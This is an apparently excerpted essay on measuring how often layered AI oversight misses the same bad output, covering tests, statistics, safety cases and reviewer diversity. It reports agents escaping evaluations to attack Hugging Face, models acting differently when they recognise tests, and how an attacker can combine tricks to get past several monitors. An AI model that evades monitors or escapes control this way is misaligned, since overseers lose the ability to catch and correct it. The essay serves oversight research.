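Using a single correlation also treats every pair of layers as equally correlated. In a stack, layer 3 receives layer 1's mistakes only through layer 2, so adjacent layers are likely to be more strongly correlated than distant ones. Li and Hai's full model can give each pair its own correlation, but it does not represent the direction in which a fault travels.

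A Bayesian network, in which the probability of one event can depend on others, can follow the training links. A small network for the three-layer stack might use these invented figures:

- Layer 1 has a wrong rule about the kind of output under review with probability 0.05.
- Layer 2 has the wrong rule with probability 0.8 if layer 1 has it, and 0.01 otherwise. Layer 3 depends on layer 2 in the same way.
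- A layer with the wrong rule always misses the output, and a layer without it misses 5% of the time.

This model adds isolated errors to the earlier two-probability model of a spreading fault. Each layer misses just under 10% of bad outputs, and 3.3% get past all three. Layers 1 and 2 both miss 4.3%, while layers 1 and 3 both miss 3.6%. A developer who could run only two layers would therefore do better to keep the first and third. This difference between pairs would not appear in a symmetric model.

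As Jackson and colleagues point out, analysts can also update such a network when new evidence arrives. If they examine layer 1 and find that it has the wrong rule for some kind of output, the probability that all three layers miss a bad output of that kind rises from 3.3% to 65%. If they establish that layer 1 does not have the wrong rule, the probability falls to about 0.06%. The beta-factor model cannot use this evidence because it does not identify the cause of a shared failure or the layer where it began. Nuclear engineers have proposed Bayesian networks for similar reasons, since the usual common-cause models do not represent how a particular fault spreads or how well a plant's defences stop it.

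The network can include more causes, such as a base model that all three layers share, but each one requires more estimates. Jackson and colleagues warn that large networks are slow to compute and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities. With only a few layers, the computation is easy and the main difficulty is the estimates. In this example, the result depends most on the chance that layer 1 has a wrong rule and the chance that the next layer copies it. If copying happened 50% of the time instead of 80%, the joint miss rate would fall from 3.3% to about 1.4%.

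## Estimating the rates from tests

The fault tree and the Bayesian network both used invented probabilities. To replace those probabilities with measurements, a developer needs a set of outputs known to be bad and a record of each layer's response to every one.

### Planting known errors

In a planted-error test, testers slip known errors into ordinary work and count how many each layer approves. Ghanem sets out a protocol for software in which the test set covers every class of error that matters. The set includes errors the producer made itself, errors that testers seeded without using the producer, and items with no error. Without the error-free items, a layer that rejects everything would look perfect.

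Some of the seeded errors should come from outside the models under test. A model asked to plant an error will plant one it can recognise, so the test leaves out the errors it would classify as correct. If the layers share its base model, they probably miss those same errors, and the stack will look safer than it is.

The producer's own errors are more like the errors that will reach the layers in use, but someone has to find them first. If the layers themselves find them, the collection contains only errors that at least one layer caught, so the measured joint miss rate is necessarily zero. An external check, such as a fresh human label or a comparison with correct answers, has to identify the bad outputs.

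Ghanem also recommends keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly, because an adversary who learns them can optimise against them. A leak could do more damage in a layered scheme. If the cases enter layer 1's training data, layer 1 may pass the right answers to layers 2 and 3, and all three will then do better on the test than in use. Human reviewers also need to record a judgement before they see a model's verdict. Otherwise the test partly measures how readily they follow the model.

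Testers can plant faults in a training link too. For example, they could add 20 small wrong rules to the labels that layer 1 gives layer 2, and count how many layer 2 learns. If it learned 16, the estimated chance of copying would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. The earlier Bayesian network also used 80%, and its joint miss rate ranges from 1.7% to 4.5% over that interval. The estimate would be useful only if planted rules are about as easy to copy as wrong rules that arise naturally, which is uncertain.

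### Scoring every layer on the same cases

A developer could test each of three layers on a separate set of a million bad outputs and find that each misses 10%, give or take 0.06 percentage points. The joint miss rate could still be anywhere from 0 to about 10%. Measuring each layer's miss rate more precisely would not narrow that range, because no output has gone through all three layers.

The table shows what the same 1,000 bad outputs would produce on average in two cases, one where the layers are independent and one where their hidden scores have a correlation of 0.6.

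| Layers that miss the output | Independent layers | Latent correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 795 |
| One | 243 | 132 |
| Two | 27 | 51 |
| All three | 1 | 22 |

Each column contains 300 misses, 100 per layer, so each layer's miss rate is the same in both stacks. Telling the stacks apart requires a record of which layers missed each case.

To reduce the number of reviews, the developer can run the layers in order and pass on only the outputs that every earlier layer missed. With 300 bad outputs and a latent correlation of 0.6, layer 2 would review about 30 and layer 3 about 12. This finds every joint miss, but it doesn't measure the ordinary miss rates of layers 2 and 3, so the developer can't compare the joint miss rate with the rate expected if the layers failed independently.

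### How many cases a test needs

If the true joint miss rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no joint misses in *n* separate bad outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 bad outputs, each caught by at least one layer.

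Even a stack with a true rate of 0.0005, half the target, would get through 3,000 cases without a joint miss only 22% of the time. Allowing a few joint misses would let good stacks pass more often, but the test would need more cases, and the testers would have to set the allowed number in advance.

| Joint misses allowed | Bad outputs needed to support 0.001 | Chance that a stack with a true rate of 0.0005 passes |
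|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 32% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 57% |

Refuting the claim can take far fewer bad outputs. If the true joint miss rate is 0.022, the modelled value for a latent correlation of 0.6, 300 bad outputs would yield about 6.6 joint misses on average, compared with 0.3 if the layers were independent. A developer who rejects independence after three or more joint misses would then detect the correlation 96% of the time, and would wrongly reject independence in fewer than 1% of tests on independent layers. A team that has planted 300 errors to measure each layer's miss rate already has the data for this check if every layer saw the same errors.

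These figures assume that the cases are independent. Testers often make a large set by rewording a small one, and 3,000 cases made from 30 basic attacks may provide little more evidence than 30 cases would. If rewording never changes a verdict, a perfect result supports an upper limit no lower than 9.5%. The problem is most serious for inherited faults, because a wrong rule affects every output of a certain kind, and rewording an output doesn't change its kind.

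Wrong labels also matter more as the target joint miss rate falls. If 1% of the outputs labeled bad are actually harmless, reliable layers will approve them, and a test with 3,000 cases will show about 30 false joint misses. Someone should therefore check every apparent joint miss by hand.

### The limits of testing for rare failures

A stack that receives 1,000 bad outputs a year and misses 0.1% of them lets one through every year on average. If a single miss would be a disaster, the developer might want no more than one every thousand years. That requires a joint miss rate of one in a million, and to support that rate, the stack would have to be tested on about three million bad outputs without a joint miss.

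Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined this problem for safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Some aircraft systems are required to fail less than once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years, so no test can run long enough. Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a system has run for some period without failing, an assessor with almost no prior information should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. Similarly, if the stack has processed 3,000 bad outputs without a joint miss, such an assessor should put roughly even odds on at least one of the next 3,000 getting past every layer.

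Much stronger conclusions need evidence from outside the test, such as a proof or long experience with very similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini did not think redundancy removed this need. Several versions of a program might fail together very rarely, but an assessor who cannot assume that the versions fail independently has to measure the dependence, which is about as hard as testing the combined system directly.

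### What unlabelled outputs cannot reveal

Grading thousands of bad outputs takes a lot of effort, while collecting the layers' verdicts on ordinary work takes almost none. A developer can use these verdicts to detect some errors, because whenever two layers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the layers are right. If all three layers approve 9,000 outputs, the record is the same whether none of those outputs is bad or 200 are.

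Li and Cai prove a version of this for supervisors that give numerical scores. Each score is the correct score plus that supervisor's error, so subtracting one supervisor's score from another's leaves only the difference between their errors. If three layers score a command's danger at 2, 3 and 4, their errors are −1, 0 and 1 if the correct score is 3, and −6, −5 and −4 if it is 8. The developer cannot tell from the scores alone which case is real, because adding any amount to the correct score and subtracting it from every error leaves the scores unchanged.

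The missing information can reverse the decision whether to train a student. In one of their examples, two possible worlds produce the same unlabelled data. A student trained on the first supervisor has a squared error 1 point higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 points lower in the other. Without correct labels, any method of predicting whether training will help must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however much unlabelled data it has.

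A limited number of clean labels can be enough to choose which supervisors to use. For *m* supervisors, the best mix depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student has. With three candidates, that means estimating at most two quantities. Like the formula for inherited errors, the proof covers only squared error and linear students. It also applies only to choosing supervisors, and showing that the chosen layers rarely fail together still takes thousands of bad outputs.

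The standard statistical methods for inferring supervisors' accuracy from their agreement assume that the supervisors' errors are independent given the right answer. A developer therefore can't use these methods to test for shared errors.

Sampling approved work and examining it more closely avoids that assumption, if the closer examination is reliable. OpenAI does something similar in its internal monitoring, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026). Small classifiers first screen for worrying patterns inside a model, and an AI reviewer also checks a random 5% of the activity they do not flag. If that sample turned up three real problems, the screen would probably have missed about 60 in all. But the count leaves out problems that the later reviewers also miss, so the sample measures only those of the screen's misses that the reviewers can catch.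 Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the screen and go directly to the AI reviewer.

To estimate how often all the layers fail on the same output, people or some other external check would have to grade a random sample of the outputs that passed every layer. If one approved output in 10,000 were bad, they would need to grade about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting errors takes less work because every planted case is bad.

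### When use differs from the test

A measured miss rate depends on the mix of cases in the test. Consider a stack that misses 0.05% of ordinary bad outputs and 5% of some unusual kind. If the unusual kind makes up 1% of the bad outputs in the test, the measured joint miss rate is about 0.1%. If it makes up 10% of the bad outputs in use, the real rate is more than five times the measured one. A developer who reports the miss rate for each kind separately can recalculate the joint rate when the mix changes, but only for kinds that were in the test.

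*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that OpenAI found that year when its staff began using a model that could work on one task for a long time. OpenAI says that its existing evaluations had not captured these failures and that it paused access to the model. It then built new tests from the observed failures and found that improving on them led to safer behaviour in use. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should reflect both the mixture of real tasks and their length. Tests built this way are more realistic, although they start from failures that somebody has already noticed.

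OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during the evaluations in which the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, so their miss rate was irrelevant. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour to an expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point in the recording where the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the point where they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran this reconstruction itself, and no independent validation has appeared. The reconstruction also covers only one case, which the designers knew about when they improved the system. Even if the case had been new to the designers, one detection in one trial would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate at 95%.

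Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. For example, a reviewer might recognise 80% of planted errors as tests and miss 5% of those, but miss 30% of the errors it takes for real work. Its measured miss rate would be 10%, but its miss rate in use, where nothing looks like a test, would be 30%. If three such reviewers recognise the same cases and are otherwise independent, their joint miss rate is 0.55% in the test and 2.7% in use. Testing all the layers on the same cases does not correct this underestimate, because the whole test is unlike real use.

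The joint miss rate understates the risk from a deliberate search, because it is an average over bad outputs and an attacker needs only one that works. If 0.1% of bad outputs get past every layer, an attacker who can try 3,000 unrelated ones without being shut out has a 95% chance of succeeding. A clever attacker would need fewer attempts, and so might a model whose training rewards it for getting past the reviewers.

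Developers can run such searches themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to escape its training environment, reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. Such searches are a good way to find faults that defeat several layers, but they don't measure the miss rate, because the share of attempts that succeed depends on the searcher's skill. A failed search shows only that this searcher found nothing in the time it had.

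### Methods that hold the error rate to a target

A developer can adjust how strict a stack is until its error rate meets a target, instead of measuring a fixed stack. In one such method, conformal calibration, each layer gives every output a suspicion score, and the stack's score is the highest of the three. The developer collects the stack's scores for 999 known bad outputs and rejects any new output that scores at or above the lowest of these. A new bad output gets through only if it scores lower than all 999. If it comes from the same source as they did, the chance of that is at most one in 1,000.

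This works however strongly the layers' errors are correlated, because the calibration uses their combined score. It takes fewer cases than the 3,000 above because its guarantee is weaker. The one-in-1,000 figure is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and the cutoff from a particular set may do worse. Calibration can also make the stack reject almost everything, because the cutoff will be very low if all three layers score even one of the 999 bad outputs as completely innocent.

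Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop the assumption that future cases resemble the calibration set. Their method chooses between an agent's proposed actions and a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing. Each overseer scores every action, and an action's penalty Δ is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. The system takes the action with the highest value of

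U − λΔ

where U is the agent's own score for the action and λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action, λ changes by η × (loss − α), where α is the target rate of harm, η is a step size and the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one.

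In the long run, the average rate of harm does not exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. Overman and Bayati tested the method on programming tasks with a deliberately misaligned agent that was stronger than its overseers, and on a set of games that record ethical violations. In both tests, the rates of harm closely matched the targets.

The guarantee needs two conditions that shared errors can undermine. First, the system must observe the harm after each action. If it detects only half of all harmful actions, it will hold the observed rate at 5% while the true rate settles near 10%. Harm that no layer detects does not affect λ. Second, the system must become safe when it is cautious enough. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the fallback, the action's penalty is zero and no value of λ will prevent it. The limit also applies only to the average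 rate, so it gives little protection where a single harmful action would be disastrous.

### Safety cases

Test results of this kind could form part of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. When Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for AI in 2024, it thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but said the argument should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe.

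In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that probably could not yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

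The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) lists many of the safeguards in guidelines that cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Developers should monitor agents live with high recall, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which a training run must stop. Recall is the share of bad actions that a monitor catches, so 90% recall is a 10% miss rate. Measuring recall for the whole monitoring system gives a joint miss rate, but measuring it separately for each monitor does not.

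By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and organised its protections into four layers so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, but this is not a measurement of how often the layers fail together. It is unclear whether any developer has published a measured joint failure rate for its own layers. OpenAI's reported miss rates for its reviewing agent cover a single layer, and the Hugging Face replay gives the time to an alert in one incident.

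OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the models, which OpenAI has found harder as capabilities grow. The proposal does not settle how the requirement would be enforced. If regulators required a joint miss rate, developers would have to measure it again at every threshold, because a more capable model may make different errors and hide them better. Supporting a rate of 0.001 would take about 3,000 newly graded bad outputs each time.

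## Changes that make the layers fail together less often

If a stack's joint miss rate is too high in tests, the developer can make each layer more accurate or make the layers' mistakes less alike. In the earlier fault tree, 1.15% of bad outputs get past all three layers, and only about a twentieth of these get through because of isolated errors in every layer. The rest involve a wrong rule that at least two layers share, so making their mistakes less alike would help more.

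### External checks

An external check, such as a compiler, a proof checker or a test with known answers, shares no learned rule with the layers. In the fault tree, it adds another input to the AND gate. If it caught half of the bad outputs that all three layers miss, the joint miss rate would fall from 1.15% to about 0.58%, a much larger drop than a fourth layer trained on the third could achieve. The developer can also run the check on the labels that one layer passes to the next, which makes a wrong rule less likely to spread.

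Ghanem argues that the weakness of such tools is limited coverage, not a lack of independence. A static analyser, which inspects code without running it, finds only the kinds of fault its designers anticipated, and it cannot determine who should have access to a file. A fuzzer, which feeds a program unusual inputs, finds crashes but not quiet leaks of data. Even the mathematical proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel matches its specification relies on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the code that starts the system.

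Checking code against a specification doesn't catch errors in the specification itself. If the specification lets all employees read salary records, code that does this can compile, pass its tests and be proved correct, and three accurate reviewers will approve it. In a fault tree, the wrong specification is a cut set with one member, which means it is enough to cause the failure on its own.

An ambiguous specification causes a similar problem. The missile specification that Ron and colleagues gave to coding agents left open which of two complementary angles a program should compare with a threshold. The two versions are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes give different results under the rounding tolerance that the specification also required. The reference program used one version, so the test counted some results from the other as failures. No tool could decide which version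 the specification ought to require, so Ghanem leaves that decision to the people or organisation the system is for.

### Fresh labels and separate training

A developer can keep layers 2 and 3 from inheriting wrong rules from the layer below by training them on fresh human labels instead of that layer's verdicts. If each layer is as likely as layer 1 to make mistakes of its own, the joint miss rate in the fault tree falls from 1.15% to about 0.59%. Most of the remainder comes from the 0.5% chance of a fault in the human labels, which fresh labels will repeat if they come from people with the same misunderstanding. Using different labellers with separately written instructions might remove some of these faults.

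Fresh labels take time, and people may not be able to judge everything that layer 3 has to review. Suppose layers 2 and 3 become less capable as a result, and each misses 15% of bad outputs through its own mistakes. The joint miss rate would still be about 0.71%. Their individual miss rates would each have to reach about 26% before the separately trained layers did worse than the original chain. This calculation assumes that the layers' own mistakes are unrelated, which would not be true if they shared a base model with blind spots.

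The loss of capability may be small for some tasks, since training through intermediate models helped clearly only with chess in the weak-to-strong experiments.

Mixing a few fresh labels into the usual training data takes less work but is probably not enough, judging by the result with 5% fresh data in the self-review experiment.

### Models with different origins

Building the layers from different models could reduce the covariance between their mistakes. To test the benefit of variety, Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three from their 48 programs and took each group's majority output. Single programs failed on an average of 387.44 of the million inputs, while groups of three failed on an average of 130.99. 11,844 of the groups (68%) never failed, compared with 27 of the single programs (56%).

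Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, but voting could not remove the geometry mistake that many programs shared. Eighteen programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs. If all 18 made this mistake, 31% of the groups would contain at least two of them, enough to decide the vote. That is close to the 32% of groups that failed at least once in the experiment. If the programs had failed independently, groups would have averaged about 0.3 failures instead of 131.

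Nogueira and colleagues compared the effects of varying the model, the language and the style of prompt. With five programs from one model, majority voting achieved 24% of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. It achieved 37% with programs in one language, 42% with programs from one style of prompt, and 44% when any of the three was mixed. Varying the model therefore mattered most. But variety helps less if it brings in much weaker members. The single-model groups were more reliable overall, at 0.94 compared with 0.91 for mixed-model groups, probably because strong models supplied more of the programs that passed the initial screening.

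Changing only the random training seed takes fewer resources but does little to stop layers from failing together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from the same base model with different seeds, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge was worth only 0.11 of an independent judge.

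Besides training data, models from different companies can also share tools, prompts and sources of retrieved information, which Ghanem includes among the things that can make two systems fail together. If two reviewers read the same document, for example, an instruction hidden in it could mislead both.

### Checks chosen at random

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows how random checks can limit the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever strategy the model behind it uses. In the paper's example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists all *J* requirements, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, checks it against fixed records, and rejects the schedule if the check fails.

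If the schedule has a conflict, each draw has at least a 1/J chance of finding it. Suppose the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least *c*. The chance that a false claim passes *k* checks is then at most

(1 − c/J)ᵏ

The organiser sets a limit, such as 5%, and accepts the schedule once enough passed checks bring the bound below it. The limit applies to every false claim, including those the model and the reviewer both tend to get wrong. With a 5% limit, covariance therefore cannot raise the escape rate above 5% of the producer's error rate.

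With 20 requirements and no checking errors, the organiser needs 59 random checks to reach the 5% limit, so it would be easier to check the whole list once. Random checks are more useful when each one is likely to expose a false claim. Freivalds' check, a random test of whether someone has multiplied two matrices correctly, catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so five checks miss a wrong answer at most about 3% of the time. Every extra check also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If 2% of checks on true claims go wrong, five checks reject about 10% of true claims and 59 reject about 70%.

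The list must include every requirement, because a conflict with a missing one would never be found. The value of *c* must also hold whatever the model answers. If a layer has learned to treat switching off logging as safe, it will get that check wrong every time, and the guarantee fails. A fixed program would be better for that check.

The evidence for the method is mainly mathematical. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another. Answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations do not show how reliably a human reviewer would carry out the checks.

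### A weaker layer with different weaknesses

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe. Besides RLHF, weak-to-strong training and iterated amplification, they considered:

- AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI.
- Debate, with a person as the judge.
- Representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

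For each technique, they asked which of seven conditions might make it fail. "Cost" means developers are unwilling or unable to accept the loss of performance that safety requires. "Emergent misalignment" means training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.

| Technique | Cost | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Judging is no easier than doing | Dangerous generalisation |
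|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

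AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, and RLHF has five of them. These three techniques are also the easiest to add to current training methods. Debate and representation engineering clearly share only one weakness, so Dung and Mai consider them a promising combination. Every technique except Scientist AI depends on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations.

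The table is based on judgement rather than measurement, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some entries also conflict with the paper's text, where Dung and Mai describe iterated amplification as possibly vulnerable to deception and collusion, and list capability gains as a weakness of Scientist AI. The number of shared weaknesses does not give a joint failure rate either, since one likely weakness could matter more than five unlikely ones.

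Dung and Mai infer that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are less correlated with those of other techniques, even if it fails more often. The same reasoning applies to choosing a reviewer. The earlier reviewers A and B each miss 10% of bad outputs, and 4% get past both. If the developer replaced B with reviewer C, which misses 25% but fails independently of A, only 2.5% would get past both. The replacement would let fewer bad outputs through as long as C missed less than 40% of them. This assumes that both reviewers must approve an output. C might still be a poor choice if it rejected many more good outputs.

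Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found a similar advantage when choosing panels of five or seven from 32 model judges. They started with the most accurate judges and replaced at most two, swapping judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy for judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels' accuracy still rose by 0.10 to 1.10 percentage points, and a measure of their diversity rose by 25% to 56%, because the strongest judges had been duplicating one another. Li, Yu and Li also proved that a more diverse panel can be less accurate, so a developer should still measure the panel's combined errors.

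### Fewer layers

Removing a layer saves time and reduces false alarms. If that layer also trains the next one, removing it eliminates a place where faults can enter. In some of the chain calculations, one or two oversight steps worked better than more.

The benefit of each extra reviewer also shrinks quickly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that adding judges to a panel from seven model families had almost no value. A standard approximation treats *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r* as equivalent to

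n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. If *r* is 0.24, three judges are worth about 2.0 independent ones, ten are worth 3.2, and no number is worth more than 4.2.

A smaller stack can therefore be safer even if its layers are individually worse. Three reviewers with a 10% miss rate each and a latent correlation of 0.8 let through 4.1% of bad outputs, while two independent reviewers with a 15% miss rate each let through 2.25%. The pair remains safer as long as its latent correlation is below about 0.3. The average between models from different families is about 0.6, so most pairs of models would not meet this threshold, but a model paired with an external check might.

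A developer could also spend the whole budget on one very good reviewer. Software engineers face the same choice when they decide whether to build several versions of a program or put all the testing into one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, noted that systems with diverse versions were more reliable "on average" than a single version in known experiments. A single reviewer can still be the better choice in a particular case. For example, with a latent correlation of 0.6, three reviewers that each miss 10% of bad outputs together let through 2.2%, so one reviewer with a 2% miss rate would do slightly better.

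### An adversary who looks for joint failures

Measured correlations may not describe what happens when an attacker chooses the outputs. After an article in the magazine Foom about Dung and Mai's paper was posted on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that an intelligent adversary can make normally uncorrelated failures happen together, which would make studying the correlations pointless. The person who posted the article accepted the criticism.

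The objection is right about ordinary tests. Suppose long comments fool reviewer A, and commands that look like routine maintenance fool reviewer B. If no test case has both features, the measured joint miss rate is zero. But an attacker who discovers both weaknesses can get past both reviewers with one command that has both features.

Feedback makes it easier for an attacker to get a bad output past every layer. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of bad outputs, an attacker who submits them at random needs 1,000 attempts on average to get one past all three. An attacker who learns which reviewers rejected each attempt might find a trick that works on each reviewer within about ten attempts, then combine the three tricks. This works only if the tricks don't interfere with one another, but the risk is a good reason not to reveal which layer rejected an output.

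Correlation still affects how hard the attacker has to work. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argued in *Redundancy and diversity in security* that a probabilistic approach is valid for security too, and that basic lessons from reliability carry over. They were considering the view that redundancy without diversity is useless against systematic attacks and that diversity itself is of doubtful value. The attacker has to find two tricks that work together unless A and B share a weakness, in which case one trick defeats both. Ghanem cites experiments by Demontis and colleagues in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others, to the extent that the models had a similar structure.

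Reducing shared weaknesses makes an attack harder but not impossible. A highly capable attacker might defeat many weak layers with little extra effort, in which case one strong layer would protect better.

### Whether human reviewers are independent

People are an obvious source of separate judgement. Ghanem expects a person's mistakes to overlap less with a model's than another model's would, because people learn differently and from different experience. Some evidence supports this, since altered inputs that reliably fool machine classifiers affect people only under severe time pressure, and even then much less. But people can share blind spots with one another, as the students' missile programs showed. A person reviewing the top layer might catch a wrong rule that began in layer 1 but miss one that came from the human labels in layer 0, especially if the reviewer and the labellers had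 the same instructions.

Seeing a model's verdict first can make a person's judgment much less independent. Suppose a model misses 10% of bad outputs, and a person working alone would miss 10% of those. Together they let through 1% of bad outputs. If the person sees the model's approval first and then misses 60% of the outputs the model missed, the two let through 6%, even though both are as capable as before.

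These percentages are invented, but experiments have found similar effects. Ghanem describes a study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices became less vigilant when automation was usually right, and that training and instructions did little to prevent this. Explanations don't necessarily help either. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which a language model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

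Having reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's answer can protect some of this independence. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who had to do this relied less on the machine's wrong answers. Ghanem also recommends planting errors to keep reviewers alert, having them practise without AI help, and keeping them organisationally separate from the people who build the system.

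Independent review takes longer than approving a model's verdict, so a developer may have to reserve it for the most dangerous actions and a random sample of the rest. A 5% sample can directly stop only about 5% of the bad outputs that every layer has missed.
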